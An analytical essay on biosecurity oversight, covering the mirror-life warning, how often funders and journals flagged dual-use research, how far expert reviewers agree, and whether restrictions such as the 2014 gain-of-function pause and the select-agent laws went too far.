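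The inquiry that changed minds began the same year, when Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks, started paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. Ornes writes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that Esvelt grew more worried as he read about immunology and how microbes compete. Since he was not an expert in all of the fields involved, he took the problem to the microbiologist David Relman in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too.

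Open Philanthropy then brought together immunologists, ecologists, plant biologists and some of the people trying to build mirror cells. They spent weeks searching the literature for reasons the idea might be wrong, according to The New York Times (2024). Vaughn Cooper, who studies evolution at the University of Pittsburgh, said they had all tried hard to refute it and could not. As a result, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and her colleagues gave up their own work on mirror cells.

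In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, together with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that spread across many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans, though they did not put a probability on this. They recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and said funders should refuse to support it. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They asked for no new restrictions on other mirror molecules, which chemists are developing as long-lasting drugs.

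### How anyone could forecast this

The forecast about mirror bacteria draws on more established biology than most forecasts about organisms that do not exist. A mirror bacterium would differ from a familiar bacterium only in the handedness of its molecules. Grown alone, on food that has no handedness or the handedness it can use, it would behave exactly like the original. Adamala and colleagues could therefore start from what microbiologists already know about *E. coli* and ask which of its interactions with other organisms depend on handedness.

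Immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and the viruses that kill bacteria attach to them in the same way, so mirror bacteria, built from mirror images of natural molecules, might escape both. Experiments on single mirror proteins had already shown that the immune system has trouble cutting them up for inspection and does not reliably make antibodies against them. Although much of the food around a mirror bacterium would have the wrong handedness, *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and natural environments and animals contain enough of these to support growth.

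Biologists could also see how the hazard would arise. Evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so a mirror bacterium could come only from long, deliberate laboratory work. Its builders would probably need mirror versions of large molecules and a method for assembling a living cell from parts, and biologists can track progress on both.

Researchers also had little to lose by heeding the warning and agreeing not to build mirror life, which makes this an easier case than H5N1. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) identifies few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition, because chemists could make the useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

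The argument is weakest where it extrapolates from molecules to whole organisms, because nobody has observed how an immune system responds to an intact mirror cell. Bacteria also carry complex sugars called glycans, whose handedness is less uniform than that of proteins, and Zhu (2025) notes that these might provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins do. The agreement of the 38 authors is also weaker evidence than 38 independent opinions would be, because they had worked through the problem together in a group that a funder had convened out of concern about it. But most of them say they began as skeptics, and some were giving up a long-held ambition.

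### A ban, and the objection that it is premature

Scientists discussed the warning through 2025 at meetings in California, Paris, Manchester and Washington. Participants at the California meeting, held at Asilomar fifty years after the first, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create it, and one, Renaissance Philanthropy, published its reasons in November 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. Ireland quotes Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not at least agreed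 on a moratorium for research aimed directly at mirror life.

In July 2026 the U.S. government went further than most funders when its new policy barred federal support for creating mirror organisms, among other outcomes. Companies can still try with their own money, and the government acknowledges that stopping them would take legislation. The policy does not mention the components of a mirror cell. It would prohibit a project to build one component only if the project carried a substantial risk of leading to a dangerous organism, which seems unlikely while so many steps remain.

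The disagreement among scientists is about components. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying since 2016 to build a simplified mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would help drug developers produce mirror molecules in quantity. WHO notes that some scientists consider it a red line. At a 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Andrew Ellington suggested that it might be one, because it could open a route to a system that copies itself. Other participants thought that large technical hurdles would remain even with a mirror ribosome, and Romy Chakraborty considered it premature to choose measures to reduce the risk.

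Zhu accepts that a rule against making dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, but he opposes halting today's research because of a distant possibility. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, while the simplest cell contains hundreds to thousands of components, many of them poorly understood. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. Zhu would make that achievement the checkpoint for new restrictions. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act and would know more by then.

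Scientists paused some molecular cloning research in 1974, and a California company still produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978. This weakens Zhu's comparison of an early halt to banning molecular cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin. The 2024 authors asked for something closer to a short pause on specified experiments than to an open-ended ban on a field, though they set no end date.

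A more serious problem with his checkpoint is that it would leave time to act only if mirror components were still far behind when somebody built the ordinary cell. If laboratories had spent the intervening years perfecting mirror ribosomes and long mirror proteins, much of the remaining work would already be done. Adamala and colleagues also describe how researchers might bypass the checkpoint by converting an ordinary bacterium step by step. Zhu replies that there isn't enough evidence that this would work, which may well be right. A better checkpoint would track work on both ordinary cells and mirror components, and apply to whichever advanced first. James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that grew out of the 2024 group, asked at the National Academies workshop for milestones of this kind, defined clearly enough that everyone would know when to stop and weigh the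 evidence.

### Did review prevent harm, or was there no danger?

Nobody is known to have died from recombinant DNA made in a laboratory, from the rebuilt 1918 virus or from ferret-adapted H5N1. This does not show that review worked, because there would also have been no deaths if the danger had been imaginary, or if it had been real and nobody had an accident or tried to misuse the work.

When a disaster was unlikely to begin with, its absence is weak evidence that a project was safe. Suppose a project seems equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years. If ten years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the project was harmless rises from 50% to about 50.3%. A quiet decade therefore proves neither the claim by supporters of review that it worked nor the claim by skeptics that there was nothing to fear.

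Review can only have prevented harm where it changed something. It changed almost nothing in the 1918 case, so it can hardly explain why nobody misused the paper. Review delayed the H5N1 papers by some months and led to a year without further experiments, and that year may have prevented an accident. But the papers still came out in full, so review cannot explain why nobody has used the published details since 2012. At Asilomar, scientists changed how they worked, and after the 2024 inquiry Adamala's group and others dropped a line of research. Review could have prevented harm in those two cases, if the work would otherwise have caused any.

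Experiments can partly answer whether there was any hazard. In the late 1970s, NIH scientists under Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe tested a version of Berg's original worry. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. The mice did not become infected. Some other arrangements of the viral DNA could cause infection, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. These results, together with decades of uneventful work after NIH loosened its rules, are good evidence that most of the experiments people worried about in 1974 were much safer than they had feared. That does not make the pause a mistake, because Berg's committee did not have those results and the pause gave people time to think while delaying work by only several months.

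A later case shows how quickly a test can settle whether a suspected hazard is real. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report of a new botulinum toxin that seemed to resist the available antisera, but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an antidote existed. Imperiale and Casadevall recount that subsequent work showed existing antisera did neutralize the toxin. Without that work, the episode might still look like a catastrophe averted. Withholding the sequence also prevented other laboratories from using it to check the claim.

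In 2010 Rafael Medina and colleagues reported that vaccine against the 2009 pandemic flu protected mice from the reconstructed 1918 virus. Many people now have some immunity to related strains, so an escape today would probably do less damage than the virus did in 1918. NSABB could not have known this in 2005, which is a reason to judge the board on its reasoning at the time rather than on how things turned out.

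H5N1 is harder to judge because the most direct test, finding out whether the altered virus spreads between people, would be unethical. The other evidence is indirect: how well spread between ferrets has predicted spread between people for other flu viruses, how often high-containment laboratories have accidents, and whether investigators ever find that someone planning an attack had studied the papers. Experts using such evidence have reached very different answers. Imperiale and Casadevall cite some calculations that a serious accident with such viruses was likely in the near future, and others that put the probability near zero. Because these estimates differ so much, nobody can say how much harm, if any, the 2012 pause prevented.

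Comparing similar work done with and without review would also provide evidence. If laboratories in one country ran the same experiments unreviewed for years, and investigators looked carefully for infections and near misses, finding none would suggest that the danger was small. Repeated accidents, even if contained, would be evidence of a greater danger before anyone died. This comparison works only if laboratories report their accidents and there are enough experiments for a meaningful count. There were thousands of recombinant DNA experiments, but only a handful like Fouchier's.

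With mirror life, scientists can look for the answer in advance without building the organism. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested exposing animals or laboratory-grown tissue to mirror components and measuring the immune response. A strong response would weaken the central argument of the 2024 warning and a weak one would strengthen it, though neither would show how a whole cell would behave. Computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against a mirror bacterium. The evidence on immunity is less certain, and Fady thinks it should be checked next. Ireland reports that his center has drawn up a list of such questions, backed by grants, and that none of the proposed experiments would bring scientists closer to making a mirror organism.

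## How often did routine screening flag research, and how reliable was it?

The H5N1 papers and mirror life received months of expert attention because somebody had raised an alarm. Most screening is more routine. Officials at funding agencies read through proposals, and journal editors read through manuscripts, to pick out the few that need a second look. Published counts of this work are patchy, but in nearly all of them reviewers flagged very little and stopped almost nothing.

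### What the counts show

Most of the older figures come from two articles. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) describes two screening exercises by NIH researchers, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects tallies from funders and journals.

| Who screened | What they screened | What they flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH researchers | 734 project registrations at NIH, 2004–2008 | 1.6%, about 12, as possible DURC; a closer look confirmed none | Holtcamp |
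| NIH researchers | 3,444 progress summaries, 2009 | 2.9%, about 100, as possibly dual-use on a first pass | Holtcamp |
| NIH | 785 projects on dangerous pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 10 as DURC (1.3%) | Rappert |
| Wellcome Trust, a British research charity | Grant proposals, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 for possible misuse; both failed on scientific merit | Rappert |
| American Society for Microbiology journals | 16,000 manuscripts, after 2003 | 3 for extra biosecurity review (0.02%) | Rappert |
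| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 28 as having dual-use potential (0.04%); editors rejected none for it | Rappert |

The rates differ by a factor of more than 100, partly because the reviewers were looking at different kinds of work. All 785 NIH projects involved dangerous agents, while the Nature group's editors saw biology of every kind. The standard for a flag also differed. A progress summary was flagged if a reader saw some dual-use potential on a first pass, while the ten flagged NIH projects had been found to be DURC.

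More recent American figures are harder to interpret. NIH officials told GAO that the agency supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the listed agents between December 2017 and June 2024. Some projects ran for several years, so the annual figures overlap. By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to the health department's panel under the 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers modified three of them, or removed parts, to make them acceptable, and the fourth got no funding.

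The four referrals can't be divided by the 200 to 300 projects to get a flag rate, because the referrals fell under the 2017 framework and the projects under the DURC policies. Agencies count the projects they find to be DURC and report the numbers to the White House, but they don't publish them. In 2026 GAO recommended that the health department release more about its reviews, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

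The four referrals also understate how often officials had concerns. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that made these referrals, had a committee that decided whether a proposal needed the panel's review. If it did, the researchers could instead remove the work in question or submit a new proposal. Screening had succeeded in those cases, perhaps usefully, but they did not add to the count of referrals. Nobody appears to have published how many there were. The referrals that did reach the panel were not all new cases, however. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), two of the first three were flu projects that NIH had originally funded in 2013 and that a 2014 pause on such funding had already covered. The panel cleared both in 2018. So in nearly five years the framework apparently brought the panel only one proposal that the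 pause had not already covered.

The Federal Select Agent Program also refuses few applicants, but it mostly screens people and premises. In 2024 it granted 4,210 approvals for access to dangerous agents and turned away 18 people, according to its *2024 FSAP Annual Report*. Most of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, had a serious criminal conviction or used illegal drugs. The program also approved seven new registrations and revoked none. These figures are weak evidence of whether anyone can recognize a hazardous experiment, since a person with a clean record can propose one.

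### Editors and their policies

A journal without a procedure for dual-use research will seldom report finding any. David Resnik, a bioethicist at NIH's environmental health institute, and his colleagues surveyed 400 randomly chosen life-sciences journals. Of the 155 that replied, 12 (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts, and nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a manuscript in the previous five years. Editors who cared about the subject were probably more likely to reply, so the true shares may be lower. Holtcamp adds that one editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without ever having heard the term, and that another seemed to think it referred to two methods of peer review. Some of the journals that reported no such manuscripts may therefore have published some without recognizing them.

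When editors worried about a paper, they nearly always published it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) lists the best-known disputes, including those over the 1918 virus, H5N1 and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. All of them ended in publication. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* describes how editors usually asked for more detail about safety and security first, and often ran an editorial on the scientific value of the work. The lack of refusals is therefore weak evidence that editors had no concerns.

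Publishers still lack a common approach to screening. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarizes a meeting WHO held with major publishers, editors and a preprint publisher on September 30, 2025. Participants discussed differing definitions of dual-use research, researchers' limited awareness of it and alternative routes to publication. They concluded that journals should assess papers more uniformly. Until journals do, an author who meets objections at one can try another with a different definition, or post the paper online.

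### A language model reads bioRxiv

Biologists post papers on the preprint server bioRxiv before journals review them, so a journal's screening comes too late for anything they disclose there. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to find out how much of this material raises dual-use concerns. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for the names of agents, technical protocols and policy terms, drawn from American and international control lists. The search matched 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

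They then took the 1,000 most recent of these and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered DURC, three covered pandemic potential, and five, which the researchers devised themselves, covered practical detail such as production methods. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged any preprint that averaged 3 or more on at least one criterion.

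The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints, including 114 on the DURC criteria. If the other 1,361 were similar, it would have flagged about 550 in all, or 1% of everything posted. That is more than 25 times the rate at which the Nature group's editors flagged submissions, which might suggest that journals overlook a lot.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because a high score meant only that a title and abstract discussed a worrying subject in some detail. One flagged preprint was about how bat coronaviruses spill over into other species, which is an ordinary public-health question. Experts did not check the flags on a large scale. The researchers did run the model on two control groups, 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 preprints mostly from outside biology, and both groups scored close to zero. These controls show that the model can tell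 virology from physics, but they did not test whether it can tell dangerous virology from the rest, which is the distinction reviewers need to make.

The scores also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the keyword-selected preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's own scores varied between runs. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance, its results ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, the usual minimum for firm conclusions. The paper also names some criteria inconsistently, so it is unclear which kinds of concern were most common. The study shows that a computer can cheaply reduce 50,000 papers to a few hundred for people to read, but not how many of those matter.

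### Why was there so little research of concern?

Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, found the low numbers odd. After 2001 the U.S. government had put billions of dollars into biodefense, much of it for the kind of civilian research people worried about, yet every discussion returned to the same few experiments.

There may have been very little to find. NSABB expected few projects to meet its definition of DURC. The NIH results fit this view, because only a dozen or so of the 734 registrations were possible cases, and a closer look cleared them all. Even Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers who thought nobody should have done the H5N1 experiments, accepted that the number was small. He told Holtcamp that overseeing so few projects could not possibly bring science to a stop.

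Reviewers may also have failed to recognize research that could cause harm. Most systems relied on researchers to raise the first concern about their own work, and Rappert cites many studies in which few practicing scientists knew much about its potential for harm. University biosafety committees may not have solved this, since Ronald Atlas, who co-wrote the 2004 Fink report, thought that they did not consider dual use and would find it a burden.

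Rappert also argues that even a well-informed reviewer would rarely object. To show that a paper is dangerous, the reviewer has to argue that an unknown person could someday use that particular result to build an unspecified weapon, while most people in these discussions take the benefits for granted. Each paper also adds only a little to what is already known, so its defenders can usually say that the danger already existed. Rappert suggests assessing whole lines of research instead. The 1918 virus papers came at the end of years of funded work, and a funder could have asked at any point whether to continue.

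This explains why reviewers almost never stopped anything. It explains less well why they flagged so little, since an editor can ask for a second opinion on a paper without first proving that its risks outweigh its benefits.

Finally, researchers may have avoided dangerous work, or changed it, before any reviewer saw it. In 2007 the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed the association's members with an interest in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents said they had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated their results because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and people who had thought about the subject were surely more likely to complete it. If none of the others had changed anything, the share among everyone contacted would be between 2%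 and 3%. That would still suggest more changes than formal reviewers were asking for, though some of these researchers may have given up harmless work.

All of these explanations are probably true to some extent. Rarity likely explains most of the low rates at journals, because most biology has nothing to do with making pathogens more dangerous. For work on the most dangerous agents, the counts can't show how much each explanation contributes, since they come from the same reviewers whose judgment is in doubt. A better test would be to have outsiders reread a sample of the projects that reviewers had passed.

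### Would two reviewers agree?

Those outsiders would need to agree on what to look for, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label had failed to make clear which research needed more scrutiny.

The 2017 framework had a similar problem. Referral depended on whether an agency "reasonably anticipated" an enhanced pandemic pathogen, but the framework gave no standard for the phrase. One expert told GAO that some readers might take it to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials at the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, although NIAID had written its own guidance advising staff to include a project when in doubt. The small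 number of referrals could therefore mean that few projects qualified or that officials read the phrase strictly.

The people who would have applied the 2024 policy expected similar problems. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day meeting of 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers in October 2024. Participants said that key terms were so unclear that two institutions could interpret the same rules differently. This was a prediction, since the policy never took effect.

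In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested agreement directly by giving several reviewers the same projects. The four projects came from iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Eighteen experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students took part, with 8 to 11 of the experts judging each project. They read a short packet on the project, worked through questions adapted from the U.S. government's guide for institutions, and rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5. They then said which of eight measures they would recommend, ranging from more training to stopping the project.

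For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts' ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research that could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%. The official questions did not seem to help much. Students rated each project before and after answering them, and on average their ratings barely changed.

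Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of the measures for a project, only slightly more than expected by chance. The experts recommended an average of 2.4 of the eight measures. Two people picking measures at random at that rate would agree on about 58% of them, mostly on which to leave out.

This matters for real decisions, which panels of at least five people usually make. Two of the eight experts who reviewed a project that used insects to spread a crop-protecting virus wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts would want to stop it, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 24% chance of including none of them. If members voted without discussion, about one panel in ten would stop the project. Whether such a project went ahead would therefore depend partly on the researcher's university.

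Real panels probably agree more than this. Their members talk to each other and can question the researcher. They also see many proposals that are plainly safe or plainly dangerous, whereas Greene and colleagues looked for projects that had raised concern but fell outside the official lists. Clear cases hardly need a panel, though, and expert judgment is supposed to help with the borderline ones.

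Agreement among reviewers would not prove them right, either. One of the four teams had tried to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches by helping it evade the insects' immune defenses. The competition's organizers considered this a near miss and added new rules on gain-of-function projects in 2019. The experts' packets left out the organizers' assessment. The experts gave the project an average risk of 1.6, and none wanted to stop it. Either the organizers overreacted or the experts overlooked something, and there is no independent answer to show which.

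### The arithmetic of rare hazards

Suppose reviewers were far more accurate than this evidence suggests. They screen 10,000 projects, of which 10 are hazardous. They catch 90% of the hazardous projects and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and most real systems would be less accurate. The reviewers would flag 9 hazardous projects and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of their flags would be correct.

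If they could cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% without missing anything more, they would flag 9 hazardous projects and about 50 harmless ones. About 15% of the flags would then be correct. Catching the tenth hazardous project, while still flagging 5% of the harmless ones, would barely change the workload, since 10 of 510 flags would be correct. In general, if *h* is the share of projects that are hazardous, *s* the share of those that reviewers catch and *f* the share of harmless projects that they flag, the share of flags that are correct is

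*hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

When *h* is very small, the false-alarm rate *f* largely determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to harmless work.

A second round of review can remove many of the false flags. If another group of equally accurate reviewers reads the 509 flagged projects, it will flag about 8 hazardous and 25 harmless ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining flags will be correct. However, the two rounds together will miss two of the ten hazardous projects instead of one. These figures assume that the second group makes different mistakes from the first. If a harmless project looks alarming to everyone for the same reason, the second group will flag it too.

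If 1 in 1,000 of the Nature group's 74,000 submissions had been hazardous, there would have been 74 hazardous manuscripts. Editors flagged 28, so they would have caught at most 38% even if every flag was correct. At the same rate, the American Society for Microbiology's journals would have received 16, and their editors sent 3 manuscripts for extra review, or at most 19%. So either hazardous manuscripts were rarer than 1 in 1,000 or editors missed most of them. The counts fit a rate of 1 in 10,000 with attentive editors just as well as a rate of 1 in 1,000 with inattentive ones.

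Rereading the manuscripts that editors passed could show which is true, but it would be slow. Even at the higher rate, a reader would have to read 1,000 to 1,600 of the Nature group's unflagged submissions, on average, to find one that the editors had missed. If the reader wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, there would be 50 to 80 false alarms for each missed paper found.

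## Where did review restrict too much?

The best evidence that a restriction went too far is a test that looked for the feared hazard and did not find it. The absence of disasters after officials lift a restriction is weaker evidence, because a rare disaster would probably not have happened in the first few years anyway. The damage a restriction does also matters. Driving a laboratory out of a field may do much more damage than delaying a harmless experiment by a week, even though nobody will ever know what the laboratory would have found. If a restriction was reasonable at the time, it is better to ask how quickly officials lifted it once they knew more.

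### Relaxing the recombinant DNA rules

NIH's 1976 guidelines were strict. A researcher who wanted to copy human DNA in *E. coli* generally needed a P4 laboratory, and the United States had very few. In September 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military research site, to try to clone the human insulin gene in a sealed facility. They cloned the rat gene instead, because it had contaminated their samples. Genentech, a California company, got bacteria to make human insulin that year. It had avoided the restriction by building its genes chemically instead of taking them from human cells.

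By then, new evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than feared. Most researchers used a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which disappeared from the guts of British volunteers within days of being swallowed. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had spent more than a year building a weakened version of K-12 for use under the guidelines, told NIH that the ordinary strain was already safe for nearly all of this work. Also in 1977, molecular biologists discovered that stretches of extra DNA interrupt most animal genes. Bacteria cannot edit these stretches out, so a bacterium carrying a random piece of human DNA would rarely make a working human protein. The polyoma experiments in mice then addressed the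 worry about tumor viruses.

NIH loosened the rules in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment level for many others. A year later NIH moved most work with E. coli K-12 to P1, the lowest level. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal by the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary, but NIH replaced the bans with case-by-case approval.

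NIH could move this quickly because it had written the rules itself. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s but passed none, so NIH could change a containment level without new legislation. It also helped that the guidelines were about accidents, because researchers can test whether K-12 survives in the gut. A rule against misuse would have been much harder to retire, since no experiment could have shown that nobody would ever misuse the technique.

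The original rules were therefore too strict for most experiments, and researchers lost time and money to them for about three years. But some caution was still justified because most of the reassuring results concerned K-12, and NIH kept special requirements for cloning the genes of potent toxins.

### The 2014 funding pause

In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It acted after the H5N1 dispute and a series of unrelated safety incidents at government laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH's infectious-disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions identifying projects and contracts it believed the pause covered.

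The pause covered some projects that didn't closely match the concern behind it. MERS, a coronavirus, kills about a third of the people known to have caught it, but it does not infect ordinary mice. To test drugs and vaccines, researchers needed mice that got sick, and one way to get them was to adapt the virus to mice. The pause applied to this work because mice are mammals. In December 2014 NIH began making exceptions for it because of its importance to public health. NIH later said that the pause had affected 21 projects and that it had released ten of them by the end of 2017, five on MERS and five on influenza.

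So officials let almost half of the projects they had stopped resume while the pause was still in force. That is a high rate of false alarms for a rule that named only three kinds of virus. The MERS researchers lost a couple of months, which was probably tolerable, but some of the other projects waited more than three years, including the two flu projects that the health department's panel cleared in 2018.

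During the pause, NIH paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. The firm's draft report, released in December 2015, concluded that data on laboratory accidents and human error were too poor to estimate the absolute risk, so it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. By that measure, many of the experiments would add little risk, while a few, such as making a lethal bird flu spread more easily among mammals, could add a lot. The firm also found that some benefits, including certain animal models, would be hard to get any other way. NSABB drew on this work in 2016 when it proposed extra oversight for what GAO describes as a small subset of gain-of-function studies.

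Some researchers doubted that any such assessment could settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service summarizes their reasons, which are that the data are missing, the harms are in the future, and people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Others replied that people in other fields routinely assess risks with incomplete data. The Gryphon study supports both views to some degree. It could not establish whether the most worrying flu experiments were worth doing, but it could separate them from the many experiments that had little to do with pandemics. The government would have stopped fewer harmless projects if it had commissioned the study before the pause.

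### What the select-agent laws cost

The laws on dangerous pathogens are the only restrictions here whose burden on a whole field of research anyone has tried to measure. Congress passed two of them after the anthrax letters, the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 and a bioterrorism preparedness act in 2002. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent, such as the anthrax bacterium or Ebola virus, must register with the government, secure its premises, and have the authorities vet everyone with access.

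In 2010 Dias and colleagues, a group led by Elizabeth Casman at Carnegie Mellon University, published a study of research on these two organisms in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers and authors before and after 2002, traced who worked with whom, and compared the number of papers to the amount of federal funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. The table uses their figures as reported by Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*, and the change in cost is calculated from those figures.

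| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on *Klebsiella*, the control organism, also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing the increases for anthrax and Ebola by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

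Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the laws. The anthrax letters brought a large increase in federal money as well as new rules, while *Klebsiella* researchers received no such increase. A field that suddenly receives far more money often produces fewer papers per dollar for a while, because laboratories spend it on buildings, equipment, and product development that leads to few papers. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories, or the growing share of salaries that universities charge to grants. Morse was not a neutral critic, since he worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and had helped design the first version of the rules in 1996, but the objections are sound. *The Scientist* covered the study under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble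 research*, which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Other results from the same study suggest that the field was not in decline. The number of papers on both organisms rose after 2002, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered, although many did not stay. International collaboration grew in Ebola research but fell in some anthrax research. In interviews, most scientists said they had not lost research partners but that sharing samples had become slower, and nearly all reported more paperwork.

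Surveys also suggest that most researchers could bear the burden. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select-agent researchers told Sandia National Laboratories that they had paid for required security upgrades with research money, and over 20% said the rules affected their ability to collaborate. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators still thought the government should regulate these agents, but the people most likely to object may have stopped working with them by then. More than one prominent scientist had announced that they would give up such work, and some laboratories reportedly destroyed their microbe collections rather than register, though nobody knows how many.

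It is just as hard to say what the rules achieved. Laboratories filed 727 reports of loss or release between 2004 and 2010 and none of theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed the missing sample. But there are no comparable figures from before the laws. Many of the listed agents are also found in soil or wild animals, so a trained person could obtain them outside registered laboratories.

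The clearest case of too much restriction was the 2005 rules, which applied the same controls to every agent on the list, although the agents differed greatly in how useful they would be to an attacker. In 2009, NSABB recommended that the government shorten the list or divide it by risk. A presidential order in 2010 led officials to pick out 13 agents for the strictest security, which added requirements only for researchers working with those 13. This correction took longer than relaxing the recombinant DNA rules, and it changed less.

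Official accounts can easily miss burdens of this kind. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety staff and companies about the select-agent rules and the policies on dual-use research of concern (DURC). Interviewees described universities that had closed select-agent programs because of the expense, and researchers who had moved to unregulated topics to avoid delays. Berger and colleagues point out that the burden of a review policy includes the time spent on every proposal reviewers read, even those that turn out not to be covered. Because these hazards are so rare, nearly all of the burden falls on harmless projects. But they found little or no quantitative data on such indirect effects, and they interviewed too few people to estimate how common the problems were.

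### The 2025 suspensions

President Trump's May 2025 order led NIH to suspend 40 projects that it judged might involve dangerous gain-of-function research. About half were on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not directly use a pathogen. NIH has since paused at least several more.

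The suspensions of tuberculosis research look like false alarms if the aim is to prevent a pandemic. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly, doctors can treat it with antibiotics, and experts do not usually expect it to cause a sudden outbreak. The 2024 policy's drafters deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off their longer list of agents.

The case for restriction is that researchers who study how the bacterium survives treatment may grow drug-resistant strains, and resistance to useful drugs is one of the seven outcomes the government wants to avoid. If a highly resistant strain escaped, anyone who caught it could be very hard to cure. But resistant strains already arise in patients whose treatment fails, and doctors need to know how that happens. A reviewer would want to ask whether a project creates a kind of resistance not already found in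 patients, and which drugs would still work. A panel can manage these questions, and they are no reason to hold up the whole group for more than a year.

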